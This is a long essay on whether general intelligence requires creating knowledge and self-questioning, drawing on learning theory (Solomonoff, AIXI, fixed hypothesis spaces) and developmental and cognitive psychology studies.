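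But a person can learn without creating knowledge, even knowledge that is new only to them. Someone who memorises a shopping list, for example, doesn't work anything out. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this sort of memory, and a tape recorder could do some of what they test. In the card-sorting test, by contrast, the examiner never states the rule, so the person has to think of a possible rule, such as "colour" or "shape", and try it. Legg and Hutter's environments all work this way, giving the agent rewards and observations but no explanations. These definitions therefore do bring in the weak reading of the knowledge-creation condition, through tasks where nobody supplies the answer.

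Minimal definitions also require a weak form of self-questioning, because an agent that sticks to its first guess does badly with the biased coins and with the cards. A definition could avoid requiring even the weak form of either ability by listing only tasks with fixed and familiar solutions, but the system that stops learning at midnight would satisfy it. So people who defend minimal definitions have good reason to accept the weak readings, and most already have. They reject the requirements to create theories new to the world and to revise final goals. Framework revision falls between what they accept and what they reject, since their tests rarely require it but a long enough list of unfamiliar environments might.

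### Whether people are general at all

All definitions that use people as their standard assume that people have general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny this. They think evolution made us good at a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't perceive what we are missing. Their favourite example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary chess programs beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Many animals also do things we can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

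Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. Ten yes-or-no questions, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a 309-digit number, for sorting those combinations into two groups. Most of these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising it case by case.

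If generality means mastering all such rules, then nobody has it, and no machine ever will. Both conditions would then be trivially true, because "every general intelligence can create knowledge" can't have a counterexample if there can't be any general intelligences. The question is worth asking only if "general" means something less. Goldfeder and colleagues think a limited generality is a contradiction in terms, but people use many words this way, just as they call a shop a general store when it doesn't sell everything.

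The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests a more moderate view in the discussion at Daily Nous. People are clearly more general than thermostats and probably more general than many animals. But with a good number of other animals, and some artificial systems, neither they nor we are more general, because each does well where the other does badly. Legg and Hutter's formula would still rank them, but Easwaran points out that the ranking depends on how all possible problems are weighted, and he doubts that there is one correct weighting. The blog post *Turing cycles* similarly describes "human-level intelligence" as a tangle of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another.

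Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to outdo people at anything important that they can do, and could also fill gaps in human abilities. They would measure it by how quickly the system adapts to new tasks, so the system needs at least the weak form of knowledge creation. It seems to need the strong form too, because research is one of the important things people do, and a system can't outdo every human researcher without discovering something that none of them knew. Although their proposal gives up on generality, it requires more new knowledge than Legg's minimal AGI does.

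## Can a learner with a fixed set of possible hypotheses be general?

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that a general intelligence must be able to learn, but they disagree about whether it could do all its learning within a fixed hypothesis space, meaning the set of hypotheses it can represent. If it could, it would never have to revise its framework, because the right one would be available from the start.

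### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose a program can learn only straight lines, *y = ax + b*, and someone gives it the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The standard method chooses the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors, which gives the line *y = 3x − 1*.

| *x* | *y* | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

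The points lie above the line at the ends and below it in the middle, which suggests a curve. But the program can't represent a curve, so it can't use this pattern. More data won't help. With ten points from the same curve, from *x* = 0 to *x* = 9, the best line is *y = 9x − 12*, which misses by 12 at both ends. If someone adds a squared term, so the program can learn *y = ax + b + cx²*, it finds *y = x²* from the original four points and the errors disappear.

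A fixed hypothesis space can still be very powerful if it contains the right hypothesis. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi observed the asteroid Ceres 22 times before losing it in the sun's glare. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) recounts how Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by adjusting six numbers in an equation derived from Kepler's laws. Six numbers were enough because Kepler had already worked out that planets move in ellipses. If Gauss had been limited to circles, no adjustment would have given him the true orbit.

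### Errors that a learner can't reach

Thomas turns this kind of limit into an argument about AGI. It depends on some unusual definitions:

- **Knowledge** is information that helps to cause its own survival, because something copies or keeps it.
- **Explanatory knowledge** is knowledge that comes from conjecture, criticism and error correction. It accounts for observations by describing mechanisms nobody has observed, and it supports answers to "what if" questions.
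- **Intelligence** is the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge.
- **Competence** is the ability to use explanatory knowledge to solve problems.

Thomas defines an AGI as a machine that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit. By that definition, a language model could be highly competent and still be far from an AGI. It might solve physics problems using theories that people worked out, just as a pocket calculator does sums without having discovered arithmetic.

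Thomas calls an error unreachable if the learner's hypothesis space can't express the conjecture that would correct it. If the line-fitting program starts with the wrong slope, it can reach that error and fix it. It can't reach the error of using a straight line. The argument then runs:

1. Any limited hypothesis space may leave some errors unreachable.
2. Training chooses among the hypotheses in a space and leaves the space itself unchanged.
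3. So a system that can correct errors without limit must be able to change its own hypothesis space.
4. Language models can't do this, so they are not AGIs.

Thomas defends the fourth step by describing how engineers build a language model. They choose an architecture, a vocabulary of text pieces and a maximum length of text. These choices define a family of functions, each of which takes a text and gives probabilities for the next piece. The model's internal numbers, or weights, determine which function in the family it uses. Training the model to predict text, imitate good answers or pursue rewards changes the weights but not the family. Engineers can change the family, for instance by adding an external memory, but Thomas counts that as an intervention from outside.

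This is correct, but it doesn't show that the family is too small. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, while a language model has billions. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as you like. Such a network could fit the curve between 0 and 3 without anyone adding a squared term. It might still predict something absurd at *x* = 100, where the right answer is 10,000, but that would be because training had found the wrong function, and the family might still contain the right one.

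### What observation leaves open

Thomas also has an argument about cause and effect that applies however large the family is. In an invented survey, half of the patients have the stomach bacterium. Of these, 80% have an ulcer, compared with 20% of the other patients. The bacterium may cause ulcers, or ulcers may give the bacterium a place to settle. Both theories can predict exactly these figures, however many patients the survey includes.

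The two theories predict different results if doctors clear the bacterium from everyone. If the bacterium causes the ulcers, the share of patients with an ulcer should fall from 50% to 20%. If the ulcers come first, it should stay at 50%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing that the bacterium is absent from removing it. *P(ulcer | no bacterium)* is the share of patients without the bacterium who have an ulcer, which is 20% in both theories. *P(ulcer | do(no bacterium))* is the share of patients who have an ulcer after someone has removed the bacterium, which is 20% in the first theory and 50% in the second. No method can calculate this second share from the survey without further assumptions.

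This result is solid, but it concerns the data more than the hypothesis space. A learner could have both theories in its space from the beginning. To find out which is right, it would have to act, for example by giving antibiotics to half of the patients, but it wouldn't have to invent anything. Thomas points out that Bayesian updating doesn't itself supply the rules for what an intervention changes, but a designer could include those rules in each hypothesis at the start.

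The argument is also weaker against language models than it looks, because much of their training text describes interventions. A model trained on reports of antibiotic trials has evidence about what antibiotics do, even though it didn't run the trials.

### What evidence adds to a hypothesis

Thomas also relies on a famous proof by Karl Popper and the philosopher David Miller. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, divided any hypothesis *h* into two parts, relative to some evidence *e*:

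*h* = (*h* or *e*) and (*h* or not *e*)

The evidence logically implies the first part, so they treated the second part as everything in the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. They proved that the evidence lowers the probability of the second part, except in extreme cases.

Let *h* be "it will rain" and *e* be "the barometer is falling". A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of both, 20% of rain without a falling barometer, 20% of a falling barometer without rain, and 30% of neither. Then she sees the barometer fall.

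| Statement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| It will rain or the barometer is falling | 70% | 100% | +30 |
| It will rain or the barometer isn't falling | 80% | 60% | −20 |

She is now more confident of rain, but only because of the part that the evidence implies. Popper and Miller concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive, and that evidence never supports anything beyond itself.

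These numbers come from the philosopher Ellery Eells's reply, *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988). He compared them with a second case, in which there is a 40% chance of rain without a falling barometer and a 10% chance of neither. When the barometer falls, this forecaster's confidence in rain drops from 70% to 60%. The logical relations are the same in both cases, and so is the 20-point loss. But the gain on the first part is 30 points in the first case and only 10 in the second. Logic alone can't explain that difference, so the support isn't purely deductive.

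Eells seems to be right, but the forecasters in both cases had thought of rain before the barometer fell. The proof concerns how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis someone already has. Bayes' rule alone shows that updating doesn't produce new hypotheses, and neither side in this debate disputes this.

Popper also showed that if two hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the evidence can't change which of them is more probable. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) adapt one of his examples in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in Raleigh, North Carolina, and black everywhere else. An observer who never leaves Raleigh and starts out thinking the second hypothesis twice as likely will still think so after seeing a million white swans.

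*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from this result that people, who do discover general laws, can't be using the calculus of probability to do so. This conclusion is premature, because an observer who starts out strongly preferring the first hypothesis will also keep that preference. Popper's result shows how much a learner's conclusions depend on what it finds plausible before seeing any data.

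### A list of every hypothesis

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to choose those starting preferences. He treated data as a string of 0s and 1s and a hypothesis as a computer program that prints such a string. His learner begins with every possible program. A program that is *ℓ* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a string *b* is then

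*λ(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))*

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *b*, leaving out programs with unnecessary bits at the end.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. One program prints zeros forever, and a longer one prints ten zeros and then ones. Suppose they take 20 and 50 bits. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has about a billion (2³⁰) times as much weight. If the next digit is 1, the learner drops the shorter program at once and the longer one becomes a serious candidate. The learner has only eliminated one of the hypotheses it started with, although the change might look like a scientific revolution from outside.

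The list also contains *y = x²*, ellipses, and every other rule a computer could follow. If a computable process generates the data, the learner never needs a hypothesis outside the list.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why a learner of this type can do only a limited amount worse than any of its hypotheses. Suppose we penalise a predictor by −log₂ *q* bits when it gave probability *q* to what happened. The penalty is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and one bit for a 50% guess. The learner's probability for any string is a weighted sum of its hypotheses' probabilities, so it is at least *w* times the probability given by a hypothesis with weight *w*. Taking logarithms, the learner's total penalty can exceed that hypothesis's penalty by at most −log₂ *w*. If the weight is 2^(−100), the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the string is.

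AIXI scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure. For each course of action, it calculates the reward expected under every program that fits its experience so far, then averages the results using the same weights. It takes the course with the highest average. It could therefore run the antibiotic trial as well as predict the survey. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that perfect intelligence may be just perfect induction combined with perfect decision making.

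If AIXI is a possible general intelligence, then a general intelligence doesn't need to be able to enlarge its hypothesis space. But AIXI isn't obviously a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires creating knowledge. Its fixed list of hypotheses contains the theory of relativity only in the way that the set of all possible texts contains *Hamlet*, which Shakespeare still had to write. An agent that found relativity on the list before any physicist had thought of it would know something no one had known before.

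Deutsch and Thomas would ask whether the learner had an explanation. Rathmanner and Hutter say that, from a purely practical point of view, only the predictions matter, not the models that produce them. The program that best predicts the planets' motions might be convoluted and have no concept of gravity. Solomonoff's preference for short programs makes a convoluted program less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen program describes what is really there.

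AIXI also can't change its final goal of maximising reward. That would disqualify it as a general intelligence for Deutsch, but not for Pinker, who separates goals from intelligence.

### Why no real learner has the whole list

Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can identify them all. So no computer can exactly calculate Solomonoff's sum, which AIXI also uses. Computers can approximate the sum, for example by giving each program a time limit.

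In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no better design will solve this problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a string of 0s and 1s that it gets wrong at every step, by always choosing the digit it doesn't predict. The string is computable, because a computer can produce it by running the predictor. For instance, if the predictor always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the string is 010101…. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same method produces a different string that defeats that predictor too.

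The weights are also a problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. In an ordinary language, the program for "zeros forever" is shorter than the one for "ten zeros and then ones". But someone could design a language with a one-word command for "ten zeros and then ones", and a learner that used it might confidently expect a 1 after ten zeros. Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program of fixed length can translate from one language to the other, so the weights they assign to a hypothesis can differ by only a limited factor.

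Neth shows that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to the first problem, which is to use a computable approximation. By Putnam's argument, every approximation gives a probability of zero to some computable string. Two approximations may rule out different strings, in which case they might never agree, and more evidence could make them disagree more. So convergence is guaranteed only for the uncomputable version, which nobody can use. Sterkenburg concludes that every real learner needs restrictive assumptions that suit only some circumstances.

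Putnam's argument does not favour Thomas, because it also applies to a learner that rewrites its own hypothesis space. Such a learner still runs a program, so it too will fail to learn some computable string. If Deutsch is right that the brain is a computer, the same is true of people working without outside help.

A learner's set of hypotheses can therefore be "fixed" in two senses. The learner might be limited to the hypotheses it can represent *now*, like the line-fitting program, or to those it could *ever* come to represent, given its program and whatever experience it might have. Every computer is limited in the second way, and every person probably is too, so only the first limit can reasonably count against a learner being general. A learner escapes that first limit if it can extend its current list of hypotheses, even if the program that extends the list never changes.

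A learner that adds a hypothesis to its list also has to reconsider its old data. *Don't choose theories* (2017) discusses how a scientist should do this after thinking of a new theory. The order in which people think of theories shouldn't affect the result, so the scientist has to redo the earlier calculations as if the new theory had been there from the start. A program that acquired a squared term would redo its calculations on its four points in the same way. This is a way to treat a new hypothesis fairly, but it doesn't explain how to think of one.

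### Whether anyone can learn a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody, human or machine, can extend the list by learning. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he considered experiments in which people learn an invented word from examples. Suppose "flurg" means "green or square". A learner sees some cards, hears which ones are flurg, and eventually gets it right. Fodor argued roughly as follows:

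1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to, and to confirm it.
2. The right hypothesis is that something is flurg if it is green or square.
3. Nobody can form this hypothesis without already being able to think "green or square".
4. So the learner already had the concept, and learned only which word goes with it.

Learners can combine the concepts they have, but on this argument they can't learn any concept that isn't such a combination. Fodor thought that few ordinary concepts can be defined in terms of simpler ones, and he accepted that even the concept of a carburettor might be innate. Experience could trigger an innate concept, but that wouldn't count as learning it.

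The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with an account of how children learn number. She thinks babies start with the ability to keep track of about three objects at once and the ability to roughly compare the sizes of larger groups. At six months they can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Neither ability lets them represent *exactly seven*.

At about two, many children can recite "one, two, three, four, five", but the words mean little more to them than "eeny, meeny, miny, mo". If you ask for one toy, they may give you one, but if you ask for three or five, they grab a handful. Some months later they learn what "two" means, and then "three". Usually between three and a half and four, they learn to count out any number in their list.

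Carey calls the last step **bootstrapping**. The child has memorized a list of number words in a fixed order but knows what only the first few mean. She notices that, among these, moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. She then extends this to the whole list, so that "seven" means one more than "six". In Carey's view, the child doesn't need the concept of seven to begin, because she can learn the word's place in the list first and give it a meaning afterwards.

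In 2006 the psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the last step has a gap, because what the child notices also fits numbers that start again after a certain point, like the hours on a clock. To rule this out, she seems to need some idea of numbers that go on without repeating. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out a set correctly still didn't know that adding one object takes you to the next number word. The step may therefore be more gradual than Carey thought.

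Fodor's argument is a serious objection to Carey, but it also relies on confusing the two meanings of "fixed". A two-year-old must have whatever it takes to *eventually* think about exactly seven, or she never would. It doesn't follow that she can think about it now, and her handful of toys suggests that she can't. If "having a concept" means only that a mind could acquire it in some way, then Fodor's conclusion is true but compatible with all the conceptual change that Carey describes.

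### Whether fixed weights fix the hypotheses

A child can use a list of words to think something she couldn't think before. A language model might be able to do something similar with text, even if its weights never change. In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built a small system that shows how a network's hypotheses can be separate from its weights. The system plays a game with rows of six positions, each empty or holding a red or blue square or pyramid. A secret rule, such as "at least one square to the right of a red pyramid", divides the 117,649 possible rows into two groups. The system is given 32 labelled rows and must label new ones.

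One network proposes rules as sentences, and another, which has learned to read such sentences, checks them against the rows. Each sentence is a hypothesis that the system accepts or rejects as a whole. For a new game, the system searches for a new sentence without changing its weights. It was better at finding the rules than networks of similar size that learned to label the rows directly. It is still limited to about 25,000 hypotheses, because the game's small language can express only that many rules. A model that can write English or Python doesn't have this limit, because a general programming language can express every computable rule.

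Suppose such a model writes a program to fit a straight line to our four points. The errors are 1, −1, −1, 1, which may indicate a curve, so the model adds a squared term and saves the new program for next time. The model has enlarged the program's hypothesis space without changing its own weights.

Turing's universal machine follows a small, fixed table of rules and can run any program written on its tape. The table doesn't limit which hypotheses the machine can test, because the hypotheses are on the tape. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that a large language model with fixed weights could simulate a universal machine if a simple program connected it to an external memory. So fixed weights don't by themselves confine a system to a narrow set of hypotheses.

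Thomas could reply that an external memory is the kind of change that engineers have to make from outside. But they need to make it only once, and after that the model selects what to write. A person who learns to do long division on paper also depends on something that other people invented. We should count the model's notes as part of the machine if we count the paper as part of how people think.

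Thomas also warns that people can easily give a model credit for their own work. In a typical conversation, the person asks the probing questions, spots the mistakes, and remembers the good answers while forgetting the bad ones. Any new knowledge is mainly in the person's notes and memory. This is a good reason to be careful with impressive transcripts, but it applies much less to a model that chooses its own questions, runs its own tests and decides which results to keep.

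Schuurmans's result, like Deutsch's argument from universal computers, concerns only which programs a system can run. A model with a notebook may be able to represent the right hypothesis and still never produce it, or produce it and then discard it. The theorems show that a learner limited to straight lines will never fit a curve and that no computable learner can predict every computable string, but they can't show how much a particular model with fixed weights will achieve with text, tools and a memory.

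Experiments can test whether a model with fixed weights can learn new concepts. Researchers could give a model an artificial world whose behaviour depends on a concept that appears nowhere in its training text, and let it run tests and keep notes without human help. They could then give only those notes to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy could solve problems that the original couldn't solve at the start, the system would have expanded what it can think about without changing its weights.

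## Do people meet the two conditions?

Apart from Goldfeder and colleagues, nearly everyone in this dispute takes people to be generally intelligent. So if many people can't create knowledge, or can't question what they have learned, general intelligence doesn't require that ability. People who just don't do these things are weaker evidence, since someone can have an ability without using it. Psychologists see only what people do, so it's often hard to tell from an experiment whether people couldn't do something or just didn't.

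### What small children work out

Deutsch's argument from language learning implies that every child creates explanations. Experimenters have tested something narrower, using toys that were new to every child. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues built a machine that lights up when certain objects touch it, and told two- to four-year-olds that "blickets make the machine go". *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes one study in which object A set off the machine by itself, object B did nothing by itself, and then the two together set it off twice. Children said that A was a blicket and B wasn't, even though B had been on the machine for two of the three times it lit up.

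Those children chose between objects in plain view. Schulz, Sommerville and Gopnik (2005), in *Causal Determinism and Preschoolers' Causal Inferences*, showed preschoolers an event that nothing in view could explain. A switch made a box glow, but only while a metal ring lay on top of the box. Then an assistant pushed the switch eight times with the ring in place, and the box glowed only twice. The experimenter then opened her hand to reveal a small black gadget she had been hiding, and asked the child to stop the box from glowing.

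The children had seen that taking off the ring would do this, but 15 of 16 instead picked up the gadget, pointed it at the box and squeezed. When the switch had worked all eight times, only 2 of 16 used the gadget. In another group the switch was again unreliable, but the experimenter mentioned afterwards that it fails unless someone pushes it all the way. With this other explanation available, only 4 of 16 children used the gadget.

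Two-year-olds also seem to look for causes they haven't seen. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, Muentener and Schulz (2014) showed them a box that flashed for no apparent reason, and later pressed a button attached to it. Eleven of 16 looked from the button to the box, compared with 4 of 16 in a group that had seen the experimenter touch the box just before it flashed.

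Children can design tests as well. In *Where science starts*, Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) showed some four-year-olds that all four beads in a set made a machine go off, and others that only two of the four did. Then they laid a new pair of beads, glued together, flat on the machine. The pair set it off, and each child had a minute to play. To find out which of the two beads works, you have to stand the pair on end, so that only one bead touches the machine at a time. Nobody had shown the children this trick, and Cook and colleagues hadn't thought of it themselves until they saw some children do it in a pilot study. Of the 20 children who had learned that only some beads work, 9 tried each end separately, compared with 1 of the 20 who had learned that all beads work.

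The second group had much less to learn from the test. We can measure how much an action is likely to teach by the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty:

*expected gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)*

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. If half of all beads work and a pair sets off the machine, there are three equally likely possibilities: the left bead works, the right one does, or both do. So *H* is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Touching the machine with one end has a 2/3 chance of setting it off, which would leave two possibilities (1 bit), and a 1/3 chance of doing nothing, which would leave one (0 bits). The expected gain is therefore 1.58 − 0.67, or about 0.9 bits. Laying the pair flat again would gain nothing, because the child already knows what will happen. If all beads work, there is nothing to find out. The children surely didn't calculate any of this, but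 as a group they acted roughly as if they had.

So ordinary children meet the weak reading of the knowledge-creation condition well before they start school. The experiments don't show whether children invent their hypotheses, as Deutsch believes, or choose them from a stock they already have. A child may already have the general idea that one thing can secretly interfere with another, and the experimenter produced the gadget just when it was useful. Either would meet the weak reading, which counts combining and exploring as creation.

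### Creativity scores

People with high intelligence scores are only a little more creative than everyone else, though you might expect a much larger difference if general intelligence required creativity. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. Divergent thinking is the ability to come up with many different ideas, and psychologists often measure it by asking for unusual uses of a common object. Its correlation with intelligence was 0.25, which means that differences in one account for about 6% of the differences in the other. The correlation was higher, up to 0.37, when testers asked for creative ideas and scored the answers for originality. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021)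 found a correlation of only 0.16 between intelligence and real-life creative achievements across 30 studies.

Intelligence could require creativity even if the two are only weakly correlated, because a necessary condition can have a very weak correlation with the thing it is necessary for. Among petrol cars on a motorway, the amount of fuel in the tank has almost nothing to do with speed, but no car moves without some. Nearly everyone who takes these tests can think of at least a few uses for a brick, so the correlations are not evidence about a person who couldn't think of any. Someone who did well on intelligence tests and never had an idea of their own would be a counterexample to the weak reading.

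According to *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, an increasingly influential view is that intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. This is the converse of the condition that intelligence requires creating knowledge. If the view is true, every creative person is intelligent, but some intelligent people might create nothing.

### Long ages without inventions

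Chen and his co-authors pointed out that hardly anyone makes a revolutionary discovery. In prehistory, whole generations seem to have passed without even a small one. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it changed its tools too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Early humans made stone hand-axes to much the same design for over a million years, but this is weaker evidence, because earlier species made most of them and it isn't clear that those species were generally intelligent.

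Deutsch thinks that prehistoric children were "cornucopias of creative ideas", but that they used their creativity to copy their elders and grew up in cultures that suppressed anything new. The science writer Matt Ridley puts more weight on population size, since larger populations make faster progress. Deutsch accepts that population matters but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, and cites ancient Athens as a small place that outdid the rest of the world.

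If either of them is right, prehistoric people were born able to discover things but lacked the circumstances to do so. But nobody can test a prehistoric child. Deutsch infers that such children were creative from his theory that nobody can learn a language or a complex culture without creativity. That inference is a fair defense of the theory against the objection that people went so long without inventing anything. It isn't evidence for the theory, because someone who thinks people can learn a culture by less creative means has no reason to accept it. The long stasis is evidence against the idea that intelligent beings regularly add to the world's knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are able to.

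### Guessing the rule

Questioning what you believe seems harder for people than having ideas. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each fitted. They were to announce the rule once they felt sure. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* reports that 23 of the 29 got it wrong on their first attempt.

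The rule was only that the numbers increase. A typical student guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. The answer was yes every time, so the student grew more confident of a wrong guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong. In later studies too, only about 20% of people found the rule on their first attempt.

Trying examples that fit your guess is usually a sensible strategy, even if it looks like a refusal to test your own beliefs. Suppose the rule had been "even numbers going up by two" and a student had guessed "increasing numbers". Trying 1, 5, 9, which fits the guess, would have brought a "no" and shown the guess was wrong. The strategy can't expose the error when the guess is narrower than the rule, and Wason had chosen his numbers so that students' guesses would be too narrow.

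*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports an experiment in which 180 people had three attempts each at the problem. In the group that got no help, 37% found the rule. A second group learned to list the properties of the example and use them to make new sets of numbers, and 38% of them found it. A third group learned to also write down the opposite of each property and try a set with the opposite property, and 78% of them found it. The training used shapes instead of numbers, so it didn't give away the answer. People were assigned to the groups at random, so it seems that roughly two thirds of those who would have failed on their own could succeed with this small piece of advice.

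Earlier experimenters had achieved something similar by adding an example that breaks the rule. About 75% of people solved the problem when that example was 6, 4, 2, but only about 20% did when it was 4, 4, 4. The people in these experiments were presumably much alike, so the difference must come mainly from what the examples led them to think of.

### Asking people what would prove them wrong

Wason's problem is a number puzzle, and people may be more careful with beliefs they actually hold. *Science as Argument*, by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn (1993), describes interviews with 160 people, from fourteen-year-olds to people in their sixties. Kuhn asked them why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. Then she asked for their evidence, and what someone who disagreed might say.

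Only about 40% of the people in Deanna Kuhn's study offered genuine evidence for their theories. She counted even weak evidence as genuine if it was distinct from the theory and bore on whether the theory was true. Many of the others described how the cause might work. One woman thought that prisoners reoffend because prison gives them food, shelter and attention, and when asked for evidence she described prison life in more detail. About 60% could think of a theory other than their own. One person who couldn't said of an imaginary opponent, "I think they'll say the same thing I'd say."

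Deanna Kuhn also asked people whether any fact would prove them wrong. *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn* (Baron, 1992), a review of her book on the study, reports that about half of the answers to each type of question were successful. Some people said a counterargument would not change what they believed. People who had some college education, or were on their way to it, did better by about 25 percentage points. Experience with the subject made no difference. Parole officers, for example, did no better on the question about crime. Five philosophy graduate students answered every question successfully.

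If general intelligence required people to be able to say, when asked, what would refute their theory, about half of these people would not be generally intelligent. That is hard to believe, so the requirement is too strong. But Baron gives some reasons to be cautious about the results. The interviewer pressed people to take a position and then treated it as theirs. Some people seem to have answered a different question, for instance by suggesting how to reduce crime. And describing how a cause works can be evidence after all, because a theory with no plausible mechanism is less likely to be true.

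Naming a possible refutation is also very different from responding to one. Someone who has no idea what would disprove her theory of unemployment will still look in the kitchen when she finds that her keys aren't in her coat. The interviews are therefore not evidence against the weak reading of the self-questioning condition, which requires only correcting errors and giving up particular beliefs.

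### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People sometimes keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The experimenters later revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance, but the students who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly than the others did. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such impressions tend to persist, so the students could question the belief once they knew about this tendency.

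How readily people revise a belief also depends on how much experience supports it. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, showed four-year-olds and university students a machine that went off only when two objects called "blickets" were placed on it together. They then tested new objects. Object D did not set off the machine alone, but D and F together did. D must therefore be a blicket if the machine needs two, but if one is enough, only F is. The children called D a blicket 66% of the time, and the adults only 24%. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru.

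The adults may have been reasonable, since they had probably met more machines that a single cause can set off and so needed more evidence of an exception. What they saw did influence them somewhat, because other adults, who had seen a machine that needed only one blicket, called D a blicket even less often (about 7%). Children also aren't more flexible at everything. When a picture gradually turns into a picture of something else, children up to the age of nine take longer than adults to change their minds about what they are seeing, according to *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change*.

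Even flexible children may be questioning very little, as the box with the hidden gadget shows. When a switch worked only some of the time, they could have concluded that some causes are unreliable. Instead they assumed that causes always work unless something stops them, and looked for what had stopped this one. The pathologist of 1975 similarly protected her rule about stomach acid by blaming contamination. The children's assumption served them well, because it led them to look for something hidden.

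None of these studies tests framework revision directly. Outside the laboratory, many people come to accept that the earth moves or that bacteria cause ulcers, usually because someone else gives them the argument. Carey's account of how children learn number, if it is right, describes an even deeper change that nearly everyone goes through by about age four. So ordinary people can plausibly change a framework with help, but it's much less clear how many could find a hidden assumption on their own.

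### Patient H.M.

Better advice or schooling might fix most of the failures so far, but brain damage can remove the ability itself. In 1953 Henry Molaison, known as H.M., had an operation for severe epilepsy that destroyed part of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he couldn't recognise the hospital staff or remember what had happened that day, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. But he could still hold a conversation, name objects and answer questions about facts he had learned long before, as *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 to 72, where the average is 100.

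H.M. did learn new motor skills, and he learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day. Later tests showed that he had also learned a little about people who became famous after his operation. But he could learn almost no other facts, and no training could have changed that.

If H.M. was generally intelligent, then general intelligence doesn't require creating *lasting* knowledge. He would also be a counterexample to any condition that requires improving one's explanations without limit, such as Thomas's definition of AGI, because he would have lost each improvement before he could build on it. On the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, he would have scored close to zero for storing memories and so fallen short of the 100% they require of an AGI.

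H.M. met the weak reading of the knowledge-creation condition if it includes knowledge that someone soon forgets. Intelligence tests contain unfamiliar puzzles, such as arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern, and he could work out the answer while the puzzle was in front of him. For those few minutes he knew something he hadn't known before. He met the weak reading of the self-questioning condition in a similar way, since he could notice a slip and correct it. If someone told him that one of his old beliefs about the world was out of date, he could presumably accept this, but the old belief would return once his attention moved on.

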